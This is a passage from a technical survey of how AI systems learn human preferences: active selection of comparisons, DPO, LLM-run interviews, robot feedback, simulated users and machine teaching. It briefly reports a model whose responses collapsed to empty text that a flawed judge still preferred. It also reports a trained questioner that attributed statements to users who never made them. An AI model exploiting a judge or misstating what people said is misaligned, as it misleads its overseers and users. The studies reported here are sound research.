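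Zhou and Biyik ran a broader test, with 12 control tasks and five ways of estimating uncertainty. Each learner started with eight comparisons and chose 60 more from a pool of 150,000, either by information gain or at random. A program supplied the answers, and about 5% to 15% of them were wrong. As each reward model learned, the researchers measured how well it predicted 3,000 other comparisons, then summarised its learning curve in one number.

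| How the learner estimates uncertainty | Advantage of information gain over random selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the trained weights) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Subspace method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble benefited most from choosing its questions, but replacing it with the subspace method would have improved the score more. Even with random questions, the subspace method scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with chosen ones. It also trained in 12 minutes, while last-layer sampling, the only other method that predicted about as well, took 13 hours.

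The selection rule also mattered. The two best methods did no better than with random questions when they used ensemble disagreement or uncertainty sampling instead of information gain. This fits what Christiano and colleagues saw nine years earlier.

Better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour, though. When Zhou and Biyik used the reward models to train agents, all the actively trained models produced agents of similar quality, close to those trained on the true reward. On a separate set of crowd workers' answers, none of the methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences among the workers' preferences, which a single bell curve can't represent.

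### Training a language model on its own answers

With language models, the learner is often the model itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model by reading a reward off the language model's own probabilities. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference:

implicit reward = β × log(probability of the response now / its probability under the reference)

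The number β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. DPO puts the implicit rewards of two responses into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the judge's choices more probable. If β is 0.1 and the preferred response has become twice as likely since training began, while the rejected one has become half as likely, the difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14. The formula then gives the judge's choice a probability of about 53%, and training will increase the difference further.

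Each comparison pushes the model toward the judge's choice with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that choice. The value of 1 − p is 0.47 when p is 53%, but only 0.02 when p is 98%. The model therefore learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly with confidence.

In ordinary DPO, the model trains on a fixed set of response pairs. In online DPO, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares some of them, and the model trains on the results before writing more. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to choose which pairs the judge sees.

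Their selection rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, where the model's responses were least probable on average, which suggests that it could have answered in many ways. From these prompts, the rule then picks the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. They compared this rule with choosing pairs at random, using the same number of labels. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

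Random selection beat active selection on average win rate against the starting model in 17 of the 27 reported combinations of task, judge and model. The gap was clearest with the strongest judges. In the three settings where models from the GPT-5 family judged the largest model on instruction following, random selection produced win rates of 53% to 58%, while active selection produced 49% to 52%. In two of these settings, the judge preferred the starting model slightly more often than the one trained on actively selected pairs.

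Active selection also took about 20 times as much computing time. One cycle of generating, selecting and training took 181 seconds with the rule and 9 seconds without it. The extra time, nearly three minutes, matters more when a fast AI judge provides the labels than when the judge is a specialist who needs ten minutes to answer.

Active selection may have had one benefit, which was protecting the model's existing abilities. Training against an imperfect judge can destroy those abilities even as the judge rates the model's responses more highly. In one run, the average response from Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, shrank from 206 characters to zero, and the judge preferred the empty responses more than 70% of the time. On the harmlessness task with the same judge, Gemma-2B's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random selection but held steady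 with active selection. The standard deviation for random selection was 15.9 points over three runs, about what one collapse and two normal runs would produce.

Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may prevent such collapses in fragile models. On instruction-following prompts, however, Llama-3.2-3B with a weak judge gained 1.1 points under random selection and lost 9.4 under active selection. In two other settings with these prompts, both methods lost more than 9 points on average. The apparent protection could be luck, because collapses were rare and each setting had only three runs.

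### Choosing between thirty models' answers

Melikidze and colleagues got a very different result. Their system, ActiveUltraFeedback, built a dataset from the answers of 30 language models. They then used this dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

Three of the tested rules come from research on dueling bandits. In the classic bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must learn which is best without wasting too much money on the others. In the dueling version, the gambler picks two machines at a time and learns only which one did better. Here, each possible answer to a prompt corresponds to a machine.

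An example with four answers shows how the rules work. The reward model predicts a score for each answer, with a range that reflects its uncertainty:

| Answer | Predicted score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 2 to 3 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| D | −3 | −3.5 to −2.5 |

InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is least certain. Putting the top of B's range and the bottom of C's into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the highest plausible probability that B beats C, 99%. The bottom of B's range and the top of C's give the lowest, 38%. No other pair has such a wide range, so InfoMax picks B and C.

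Double Thompson sampling draws a random plausible score for every answer and picks the answer with the highest score, then repeats the draw to choose the second answer. It will usually pick A and B. MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case chance of beating any rival, which is A, and pairs it with the rival that could most plausibly beat it, which is B.

The researchers' own rules are designed to pick two answers that differ widely in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) picks the answer with the highest score in one random draw and the answer with the lowest score in another, so it will usually pick A and D. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible probability that one answer beats the other, which is also A and D, at 99.9%.

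The last two columns show how much each dataset improved a model's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting model averaged 0.506 on four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. The starting score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, was 0.290.

| Rule | Pair in the example | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain in reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
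| Random selection | Any | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | B and C | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Usually A and B | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A and B | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | Usually A and D | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | A and D | 0.120 | 0.339 |

For fine-tuning, all three bandit rules did worse than random selection, while the two rules that look for large gaps, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did far better than random. With either of these two, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better model than 60,000 randomly selected ones. About five sixths of DRTS's advantage over random selection came from the tests of truthfulness and general answer quality, and the gains in mathematics and instruction following were much smaller.

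Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good answers, as their designers intended. A gambler benefits from comparing the two best machines because every other choice loses money. But showing a judge a bad answer does no harm when training a language model, and the model may learn more from a good answer paired with a bad one.

The ranking changes for reward models, where random selection did well. InfoMax's small lead over it is just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues count as significant. DRTS and DeltaUCB still did better than random selection, but they saved fewer labels because they needed about 40,000 comparisons to match a reward model trained on the original UltraFeedback dataset, the source of the prompts.

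DeltaQwen, which asks no questions, had the best fine-tuning result. It always pairs an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and treats the larger model's answer as better. It improved the fine-tuned model by 0.137 but the reward model by only 0.100, far less than random selection did. A reward model trained on those pairs gets answers from only two models, and may learn to distinguish between the two instead of learning what makes an answer good. DeltaQwen also did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with two similar training methods, IPO and SimPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best rules with both, although random selection came much closer to them when it had plenty of data.

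### Why did the two studies disagree?

Both studies used AI judges in place of people. Melikidze and colleagues had a large language model score each answer separately for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and counted the answer with the higher average as the winner. Oh and colleagues used reward models and GPT-5. These judges don't get tired, and each applies roughly the same standard throughout. The results therefore show how many AI judgments a selection rule can save, but the number of human answers saved could be quite different.

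The studies also drew their pairs from different pools. Thirty models of different sizes and families produce both excellent and terrible answers, so a rule that looks for large gaps in quality can find them. In online DPO, all the answers to a prompt come from one model at one point in training, so the best and worst are likely to be closer in quality. Oh and colleagues argue that such a pool is already informative enough that random pairs suffice. It is equally possible that the pool contains few pairs worth finding.

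Both winning rules in ActiveUltraFeedback favor pairs with large gaps, as does the losing rule in Oh's study, but they measure the gaps differently. DRTS and DeltaUCB use a separate reward model that learns from the judge's earlier answers and estimates its own uncertainty. Oh's rule uses the implicit reward of the model being trained. At first, that model is identical to the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the rule has no basis for choosing between pairs. Later, a large implicit gap shows which answer training has already made more likely. If the judge agrees with that ranking, the model learns little from the pair, because DPO scales its update by 1 − p. This could explain why the rule did no better than chance, though Oh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

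The training goals differed too. Melikidze and colleagues built a dataset once and scored the trained model on benchmarks. Oh and colleagues collected new pairs throughout training and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model to the starting model. Model size is a less likely explanation, since the largest model in Oh's study had 7 billion parameters and the one in Melikidze's had 8 billion. We can't tell from either study what would happen with much larger models.

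With so many differences, the two results don't contradict each other. Running DeltaUCB on answers from a single model would show how much of its advantage depends on the pool.

### Near-ties or large gaps?

Zhao and Jun's rule selects pairs whose order is still uncertain, which are often near-ties, while DRTS and DeltaUCB select pairs with the largest gaps they can find. Part of the conflict comes from using "near-tie" to describe both the agent's predictions and the person's preferences. The agent predicts a near-tie for the pairs that information gain favours, such as the long and short drafts, but the person strongly prefers one of the two.

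Two answers can also be equally good without being alike, and Shen and colleagues' formula helps in that case. If a reward model has two features, detail and warmth, each with a weight of 1, then for a single pair the first part of the formula becomes the sum of the squared differences between the two answers in detail and in warmth.

| Difference in detail | Difference in warmth | Difference in score | Information |
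|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.04 |

In the top row, the answers are nearly identical, so the person's choice reveals almost nothing. In the middle row, one answer is detailed but cold and the other is brief but warm. They have the same score, and the choice shows how the person weighs detail against warmth. In the bottom row, one answer is better in both respects, and the model already predicts that the person will pick it. The answers differ in content by the same amount in the middle and bottom rows, but the middle comparison provides about 100 times as much information.

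When two answers differ in only one feature, a larger difference in content also means a larger difference in score, so under the formula, information is highest at an intermediate difference. With a weight of 1, that difference is about 2.4 units, and the person would pick the better answer 92% of the time. A comparison is less informative at 0.2 units because the answers are too alike, and at 8 units because the choice is too obvious.

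Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two versions of the D-optimal rule gave the best and most stable results. Uncertainty sampling, which picks pairs only for their similar scores, did worse, as did a rule that picks pairs only for the largest predicted gap. Smaller batches also helped the D-optimal rule, and they were practical because retraining the small reward model took only minutes. However, the labels came from other reward models, and Zhao and Jun's rule beat D-optimal design on human judgments.

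Much of the remaining conflict comes from what the comparisons are used for. Fisher information measures how precisely a judge's choice determines a reward function, but DPO also trains the model directly on the pair, making one response more likely and the other less likely. When two responses are almost equally good, learning to prefer one does little to improve the model, and a careless judge may choose the wrong one. A large gap in quality makes the judge more likely to be right and gives the model a clearer training signal.

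The results from ActiveUltraFeedback support this explanation. Reward models trained on data from InfoMax and DRTS were about equally good, with gains of 0.297 and 0.312. But fine-tuning on the same data improved the model by only 0.016 with InfoMax, compared with 0.127 with DRTS. The comparisons DRTS chose were therefore much more useful as examples of how to answer, even though both sets were about equally useful for learning what the judge prefers.

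Choosing pairs with large gaps did not harm the reward models, and DeltaUCB produced the best one. This may be partly because DeltaUCB accounts for the uncertainty of a gap as well as its size. It selects pairs by their largest plausible gap, so it can choose a pair whose gap is moderate but uncertain over one whose gap is slightly larger but precisely estimated.

### Letting the model label the easy cases

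A selection rule usually leaves most of the pool unlabelled. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) has the language model label the cases it is likely to get right and saves the outside labels for the others. The model answers each question eight times. The most common final answer becomes the preferred response, and the least common becomes the rejected one. If seven of the eight attempts agree, the model is probably right. If the most common answer appears only twice, the pair is a candidate for an outside label.

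A model can also make the same mistake eight times, so CoAct sends some of the consistent answers for checking too. It picks questions that are unlike those the model has already answered correctly. On one set of school mathematics problems, 83% of the consistent answers chosen this way were wrong. CoAct also uses questions the model got right as examples for writing new ones, and labels the new questions itself.

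The researchers ran four rounds with 300 outside labels each. GPT-5 again provided the labels in place of people, using the correct answers for reference. The table shows the final accuracy of Llama3-8B on three sets of problems. "Older active rule" is the best of three earlier rules. It combines uncertainty about the answers with uncertainty about the preference.

| Problems | Random selection | Older active rule | CoAct's selection alone | Full CoAct |
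|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 34.6% | 39.4% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.1% | 13.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Physics (WebInstruct) | 9.6% | 14.9% | 13.5% | 16.0% |

CoAct's way of choosing questions did worse than the older rule on all three sets. The full system came out ahead because it also trained on pairs it had labelled itself and on new questions it had written. A learner with few outside labels may therefore gain more from using the rest of the pool than from a better selection rule. Using the rest of the pool works best when the model already has some ability. On competition mathematics, where Llama3-8B started at under 5%, CoAct was behind every other method after the first round. The approach also depends on there being a correct answer, because agreement among a model's responses is evidence that a solution to an equation is right,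 but not that a reader will like a poem.

The same experiments test Oh and colleagues' idea that selection can do little to improve strong models. Qwen3-4B started at 88% on school mathematics, and all the methods finished within 1.3 points of one another. On competition mathematics, it started at 69%, and random selection slightly beat all three older rules. On physics problems, it started at 36% and reached 44% with random selection, compared with 48% to 52% with the older rules. So selection can still help a capable model, at least on tasks where the model has a lot left to learn.

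## How do language models ask people what they want?

A comparison between two options gives at most one bit of information. A language model can instead ask an open question, such as "What would make this draft more useful?" If the user is equally likely to make any of 16 remarks in reply, the remark carries 4 bits, as much as four ideal comparisons. Some of that information reflects the user's choice of words, so the agent learns somewhat less than 4 bits about their preferences.

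In an open answer, a person can also mention something the agent had no way to represent. If a robot has no feature for noise, it can't learn from comparisons that a motion was too loud, but a person who is asked what was wrong can say so.

However, the agent has to interpret the answer. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a choice between two options into an update to the agent's estimate of what the person wants, but there is no such formula for a sentence. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who enjoys articles about tennis. The user might follow the professional tour or want to improve their serve.

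### Interviews by GPT-4

Li, Tamkin and colleagues called their method generative active task elicitation (GATE). They prompted GPT-4 to interview people for five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. One version asked open questions, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third made up examples for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cooking. GPT-4 then read the transcript and estimated how likely the person was to say yes to each of several new cases, which the person judged separately.

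The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method. Some wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed. For the article task, two other groups labelled existing news stories. One group saw random stories, and the other, the active learning baseline, saw stories from 15 clusters in rotation.

The interviews improved GPT-4's predictions on all three subjects, although for email addresses the improvement was significant only with made-up examples. Yes-or-no questions worked better than the written paragraphs on every subject, but the difference wasn't significant for stealing bread. On articles, the interviews also did significantly better than labelling stories, and open questions did best.

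This is weak evidence against active learning, because the baseline never used a person's answers to choose the next story. In exploratory tests with simulated people, the researchers had found no significant difference among the baseline's selection rule, uncertainty sampling and random selection. The comparison with the baseline is better evidence that five minutes of conversation can reveal more than five minutes of labelling.

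People generally rated the interviews as less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. The paragraphs could also be wrong. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. On that task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information.

### Dividing the work with a Bayesian model

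GPT-4 had no explicit belief about the person in these interviews, so it could not calculate how much a question would reveal. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave that job to a separate Bayesian model. Their system, OPEN, recommends news articles in six steps:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science.
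2. GPT-4 ranks the features by importance. The Bayesian model starts with a belief centred on zero for every weight, and makes it wider for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. The Bayesian model considers options that each have exactly two of the ten features. There are 45 such options, which make 990 different pairs, and it selects the pair with the highest information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns the pair into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option.
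5. The person picks an option, and the Bayesian model updates the weights using the Bradley-Terry formula.
6. To predict a choice between two real articles, a language model scores both on the ten features, and the Bayesian model applies the weights.

For example, step 3 might choose to compare "science and cooking" with "politics and celebrities". The Bayesian model stores this pair as two lists of ten zeros and ones. GPT-4 could turn the pair into a choice between an article on the chemistry of bread and one on actors who run for office. If the person picks the bread article, the estimated weights for science and cooking go up, and those for politics and celebrities go down.

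About 40 people used each version of the system for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN's predictions improved the most, on a measure that also rewarded early improvement. The Bayesian model helped both by choosing questions and by predicting choices. Its questions worked better than comparisons GPT-4 generated when the prediction method was the same, and it predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from a transcript of the same questions and answers.

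The phrasing of the questions also mattered. Participants who had to read the lists of features themselves gave much less useful answers, and one was "thoroughly confused". People were also poor at stating their own weights. Their rankings of the ten features by importance predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned, partly because a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than the next.

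However, OPEN loses much of the benefit of open questions. A user who cares about something outside the ten features has no way to add it. GPT-4 made far better predictions from answers to open questions than from comparisons, but OPEN's Bayesian model couldn't use those answers. The open interviews also had problems, as one participant felt that the chatbot had "its own 'agenda'", and another complained that it kept repeating the same question.

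### Do models ask good questions unaided?

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ten sets of problems, from competition mathematics to social reasoning. Each simulated user had hidden preferences about how the answer was presented, such as how much jargon it used. The researchers told the models to find out these preferences and allowed them up to five turns.

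In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, the model's answers suited users less well when it asked questions first than when it answered directly. The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average. Conversations with more questions tended to produce better-suited answers (correlation 0.445). But when the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, asking more helped on social problems but hurt on mathematics and science.

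The models solved 65.2% of the problems when they ignored preferences, 61.8% when the researchers gave them the full list of preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask. More of the loss therefore came from adapting the answers to people's preferences than from having to ask about them.

The newest models tested date from 2025, and later ones may ask better questions. Another weakness of the benchmark is that language models decided which preferences mattered for each problem. When three people checked a sample in which half the preferences were labeled relevant, their majority view agreed with the labels only 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model could therefore ask a question that a real user would find sensible and get no credit for it.

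### When one answer makes another question unnecessary

Suppose a user asks an assistant why people might walk to work instead of driving. The assistant asks whether a chatty tone would be all right, and the user replies, "No, it's for a report to the council." The assistant can now skip the question it had planned to ask next, about humour. The reply also suggests that the user will want sources, which the assistant hadn't thought to ask about.

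Data from earlier users can show when an assistant can safely skip a question. Suppose that 50 of 100 earlier users wanted a chatty tone, and 40 of those also wanted humour. Of the 50 who wanted a formal tone, only 2 wanted humour. Before asking anything, the assistant estimates a 42% probability that a new user wants humour, which leaves 0.98 bits of uncertainty. If the user wants a formal tone, the probability falls to 4% and the uncertainty to 0.24 bits, so asking about humour is hardly worthwhile. If the user wants a chatty tone, the probability rises to 80%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the assistant should still ask.

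*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system built on this principle. CAPE first trains on complete profiles of other users, learning to predict each preference from the rest. It covers 15 possible preferences for each problem, although a typical user cares about only two to four. It asks a new user to rate five of them from 1 to 5, and uses each answer to update its predictions for all the others. In the paper's example, if a user rates conversational tone 1, CAPE next asks about formal definitions, but if the user rates it 5, CAPE asks about humour. GPT-4.1 then writes a response to fit the predicted profile.

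The researchers tested CAPE on four of PrefDisco's problem sets. On their scale, a score of 0% means a response is as good as a generic one, and 100% means it is as good as one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, prompted to ask | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Same model, trained to ask by reinforcement learning | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
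| No questions, average user's preferences assumed | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
| CAPE | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

A method that asked nothing and assumed average preferences beat the trained language model on three of the four sets. The trained model had mostly learned a fixed list of questions, and on mathematics it asked every user the same ones. When two users answered a question differently, CAPE asked them different next questions 39% to 62% of the time. Even so, CAPE's five questions improved the assistant's results by only about 4 to 6 percentage points over asking nothing.

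CAPE's method of choosing questions accounted for little of that gain. When it picked questions at random, its responses scored just 0.01 lower on a five-point scale than with the best selection rule. By another measure, five chosen questions helped as much as six random ones. Most of the benefit came from using each answer to predict preferences the system hadn't asked about. Similarly, in Zhou and Biyik's robotics experiments, a better belief helped more than better questions.

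CAPE's results depend on how strongly a person's preferences are correlated. Language models wrote all the user profiles in these tests, and the profiles may be more predictable than real people. If real preferences are less closely related, each answer will reveal less about a person's other preferences, and the system will have to ask about more of them directly.

### From broad questions to specific ones

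Another approach is to train a language model on examples of good question sequences. People rarely write these down, so *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) creates them by taking finished user profiles apart.

One profile describes a film fan who likes action and comedy, silly humour, and the directors Steven Spielberg, Michael Bay and Ron Howard, but has little interest in animated musicals. A large model writes a question for each item and orders the questions from general to specific. The program then removes the most specific item, animated musicals, and records the question that would recover it. It does the same for the directors, then the humour, and finally the genres, which leaves the profile empty.

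A smaller model, Gemma 7B, learns to do this in reverse. If the profile is empty, it should ask about genres, and if only the directors and the musicals are missing, it should ask about directors. In tests, the trained model usually asked about genre and era first, then directors and visual style, and finally details such as special effects. This order keeps the model from asking about a subgenre before it knows whether the user likes the genre.

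The researchers let the model ask a simulated user up to ten questions, then compared the profile it built with the user's true profile. Training raised the ROUGE score from 0.40 to 0.68 and the BLEU score from 0.28 to 0.49. Both scores measure how much the wording of two texts overlaps. Keeping a record of past questions as well as answers helped the trained model avoid repeating itself. The untrained model did worse with this record because it replaced repeated questions with new ones that revealed little.

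These scores show that the model learned to recover profiles of this kind, which a language model had written from people's film ratings. Part of the gain may have come from learning which headings the profiles usually contain. The researchers did not test whether the questions led to better film recommendations, or whether real people could answer them.

### Telling a robot what to change

People can also comment on something the agent has done. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a robot shows a person one motion, and the person types how it should differ, for example "move farther from the stove".

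The robot first has to learn what such phrases mean. The researchers trained it on pairs of motions, and each pair came with a phrase describing how the second motion differed from the first. "Faster" meant only that the second motion was faster, not that anyone preferred it. The robot learned to place motions on a kind of map, where each phrase is a step in some direction.

Suppose the map has two axes, distance from the stove and speed, and the robot's motion is at (0.2, 0.5). "Move farther from the stove" is a step of 0.3 along the first axis, so the person would prefer a motion at (0.5, 0.5), which means that distance has a positive weight. The person could also have said "move faster", which would have led to (0.2, 0.8), but mentioned the stove instead. The program therefore assumes that (0.5, 0.5) is also better than (0.2, 0.8), which means that distance has a larger weight than speed.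 Every other remark the person could have made provides another comparison.

Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each gave 20 remarks in one session and answered 20 comparisons in another, and half of them gave the remarks first. Their ratings of the robot's best motion rose faster with remarks (p < 0.05), and their scores in a survey afterwards were 23.9% higher on average. Each remark, including the typing, took 11.3% less time than a comparison because people had to watch only one motion. Even so, more people found comparisons convenient (eight of the ten) than remarks (six).

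In a separate study, ten people commented on motions that the robot had chosen by information gain or at random. Choosing by information gain led to slightly better ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. The robot asked about 20 of only 32 available motions, so the two methods must have shown many of the same ones.

The robot could understand only remarks about things it had seen in training: its speed, its distance from the pan, and how well it picked up the spoon. It wouldn't have understood a complaint about noise. Hirota and colleagues also point out that people often say vaguer things, such as "Be careful around that stove", which their method can't yet connect to a particular change.

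### Working out what an answer means

A follow-up question can clear up a vague answer, but it can also reveal further complications. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents Attrify, a system that turns descriptions such as "takes a clear stance" into small programs for scoring essays. Before writing a program, Attrify estimates how many interpretations the description allows and asks a question if there are too many.

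With 32 participants, the estimated ambiguity rose after 46.2% of follow-up answers and fell after 48.4%. One person first asked for strong reasoning, then added that it should use empirical evidence, come from peer-reviewed sources, and tie its findings together. The additions made the request more detailed, but its ambiguity score rose from 39 to 62 because there were more parts to interpret and combine.

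Participants found that Attrify helped them express what they meant no better than an ordinary chatbot that wrote scoring programs at every step. Some of its questions did help. One participant had asked for clarity, and when Attrify asked if that was all, they thought of other qualities. Another didn't care whether stories left loose ends but couldn't get Attrify to move on from the subject. A third complained of its "fundamental absence of taste".

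Many of the programs were also crude. Across both systems, 63% relied on fixed word lists, and 38% gave a score of zero to more than half of the essays in a sample. People can feel understood after a conversation even if the agent has reduced their answer to a keyword search.

### Simulated users and real ones

People took part in the studies of GATE, OPEN, the robot arm and Attrify. Language models played the users in the tests of PrefDisco, CAPE and the film questioner.

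Simulated users can hide mistakes that a person would notice. Bose and colleagues trained one questioner with a cooperative simulated user that elaborated on its answers. In one conversation, the questioner began every question with "You mentioned" or "You also mentioned", followed by something the user had never said. The simulated user answered as if it had, so the training didn't correct the habit. For their main tests, the researchers used simulated users who answered briefly and volunteered nothing.

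How well a simulation works also depends on the subject. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people's judgments about articles and email addresses, but not about stealing bread. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real users. The simulators made the tasks easier for agents and gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than real ones. They were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

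These differences can change a study's conclusion. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested two ways of learning a person's style from their edits to summaries. With simulated users, both methods beat a system that learned nothing, and they did so after one edited summary. With 30 people, one method produced no significant improvement across ten summaries. The other did, but everyone who used it seemed to be just deleting sentences, which the researchers took as a sign of fatigue. The system in this study learned from edits instead of asking questions, but a system that asks questions could have the same problem if it is tested only on simulated users.

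### When do people tire of answering?

In PrefDisco, the benefit of further questions levelled off after three to five turns. The users were simulated and don't get tired, so this suggests when answers stop being useful but not when people would lose patience.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, directly measured the effort of giving preferences. Participants answered a questionnaire, made comparisons, and commented freely on videos of the robot. The comparisons caused severe fatigue. Participants completed about 41 comparisons before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, and that number was barely enough for the method to work. Free comments were less demanding than comparisons on every measure, and about as easy as the questionnaire. But the program was working through every pair of settings, and a good selection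 rule might have needed far fewer comparisons.

Participants in the OPEN study found comparisons about as demanding as open questions, but they only had to choose between short descriptions of articles. Watching two robot motions takes longer than reading two headlines, while an open question requires people to compose an answer. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looking for live events spent 36.8% of their time writing and waiting when they used a chatbot, compared with 2.6% when they used filters. They were writing requests rather than answering questions, but typing an answer also takes effort.

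The wording of a question can also make it tiring. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many questions an agent may ask. In its burden study, people read pairs of conversations and judge which would be more tiring for the user. Some pairs contain the same number of questions, so any difference in their ratings would have to come from something else, such as how readable the questions are or whether the agent explains why it is asking.

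## What changes when the person is deliberately teaching?

In the chair example, a person who knows their price limit can teach it to the agent with two examples, such as "I'd buy it at $700, but not at $701". Two are enough however wide the range of possible prices is, because the person doesn't have to search for the limit.

### The fewest examples that will do

Learning theorists call these two examples a teaching set. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu define a teaching set for a rule as a set of examples that no other candidate rule is fully consistent with. The teaching dimension of a rule is the size of its smallest teaching set. The teaching dimension of a class of rules is the largest teaching dimension of any rule in the class. For price limits, it is 2.

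Teaching helps even more with the thermostat, which may have to ask about 39 of the 40 temperature bands to find the comfortable one. A person who knows the band can teach it with one example, such as "I'm comfortable at 21.2°C". But if the thermostat must also allow for someone who is never comfortable, that person has to say no to all 40 bands, because each no rules out only one. Adding this one candidate raises the teaching dimension of the class from 1 to 40.

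### Adding examples to the agent's own questions

A person can also teach while answering an agent's questions. If the agent asks whether the user would buy the chair at $500, the user can reply, "Yes, and I'd still buy it at $700." *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (Wang, Singla and Chen, 2021) analyses this kind of exchange. In each round, the learner asks a question, and the teacher answers it truthfully and adds one more example. Both the question and the added example count towards the total effort.

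They prove that the best possible teacher needs at most twice as many examples as the smallest teaching set contains. The teacher can ignore what the learner asks and present the teaching set one example at a time, so at worst each useful example comes with one useless question. For the chair, the teacher needs at most four examples, whether there are a thousand possible prices or a million. A learner without a teacher needs more answers as the number of prices grows, so it can need arbitrarily many times more examples than a learner with a teacher.

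The guarantee applies to a teacher who plans the whole sequence and may add any example. Wang and colleagues also studied a greedy teacher, who adds whichever example immediately rules out the most candidate rules. When the teacher may add only certain examples, the greedy teacher can need on the order of √N examples for N candidates where the best teacher needs a small number that doesn't grow with N. Even without restrictions, a learner that efficiently halves the candidates by itself sometimes needs fewer examples than it would with a greedy teacher's help.

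In simulations, a learner had to sort pictures of insects into two species. A greedy teacher who could add any picture to its answer reduced the average cost. In other versions, the teacher could add only pictures that closely resembled the one in the question but showed the other species, or very different pictures of the same species. When these limits were tight, the cost was usually higher than when the learner worked alone, because the extra pictures mostly gave the same information as the answer.

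### Why people rarely teach this well

People should simply state a preference when they can, as with a price limit. But they often know what they want without being able to put it in a form the agent can use. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* describes someone who wants a program to extract certain information from web pages. This person can pick out very good examples of the information but can't write down the model that would find it. Preferences can be similar, as the OPEN study found when participants were asked to rank what mattered to them.

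A teacher also has to know how the learner learns. Suppose an agent learns one weight, w, from a single example in which a feature has the value x and the person gives a rating of y. A common method called ridge regression pulls the estimate towards zero:

w = (x × y) / (x² + λ)

The number λ sets the strength of the pull. If the person's true weight is 1, the honest rating for an example with x = 1 is also 1. An agent with λ = 0 learns the right weight from that rating, but an agent with λ = 1 learns 0.5. A person who knows this can exaggerate and give a rating of 2, so that the agent with λ = 1 learns the right weight. But if the agent's λ is actually 2, it learns 0.67 from the exaggerated rating. If that agent knew the person had assumed λ = 1, it could correct the mistake by treating the rating as a 3.

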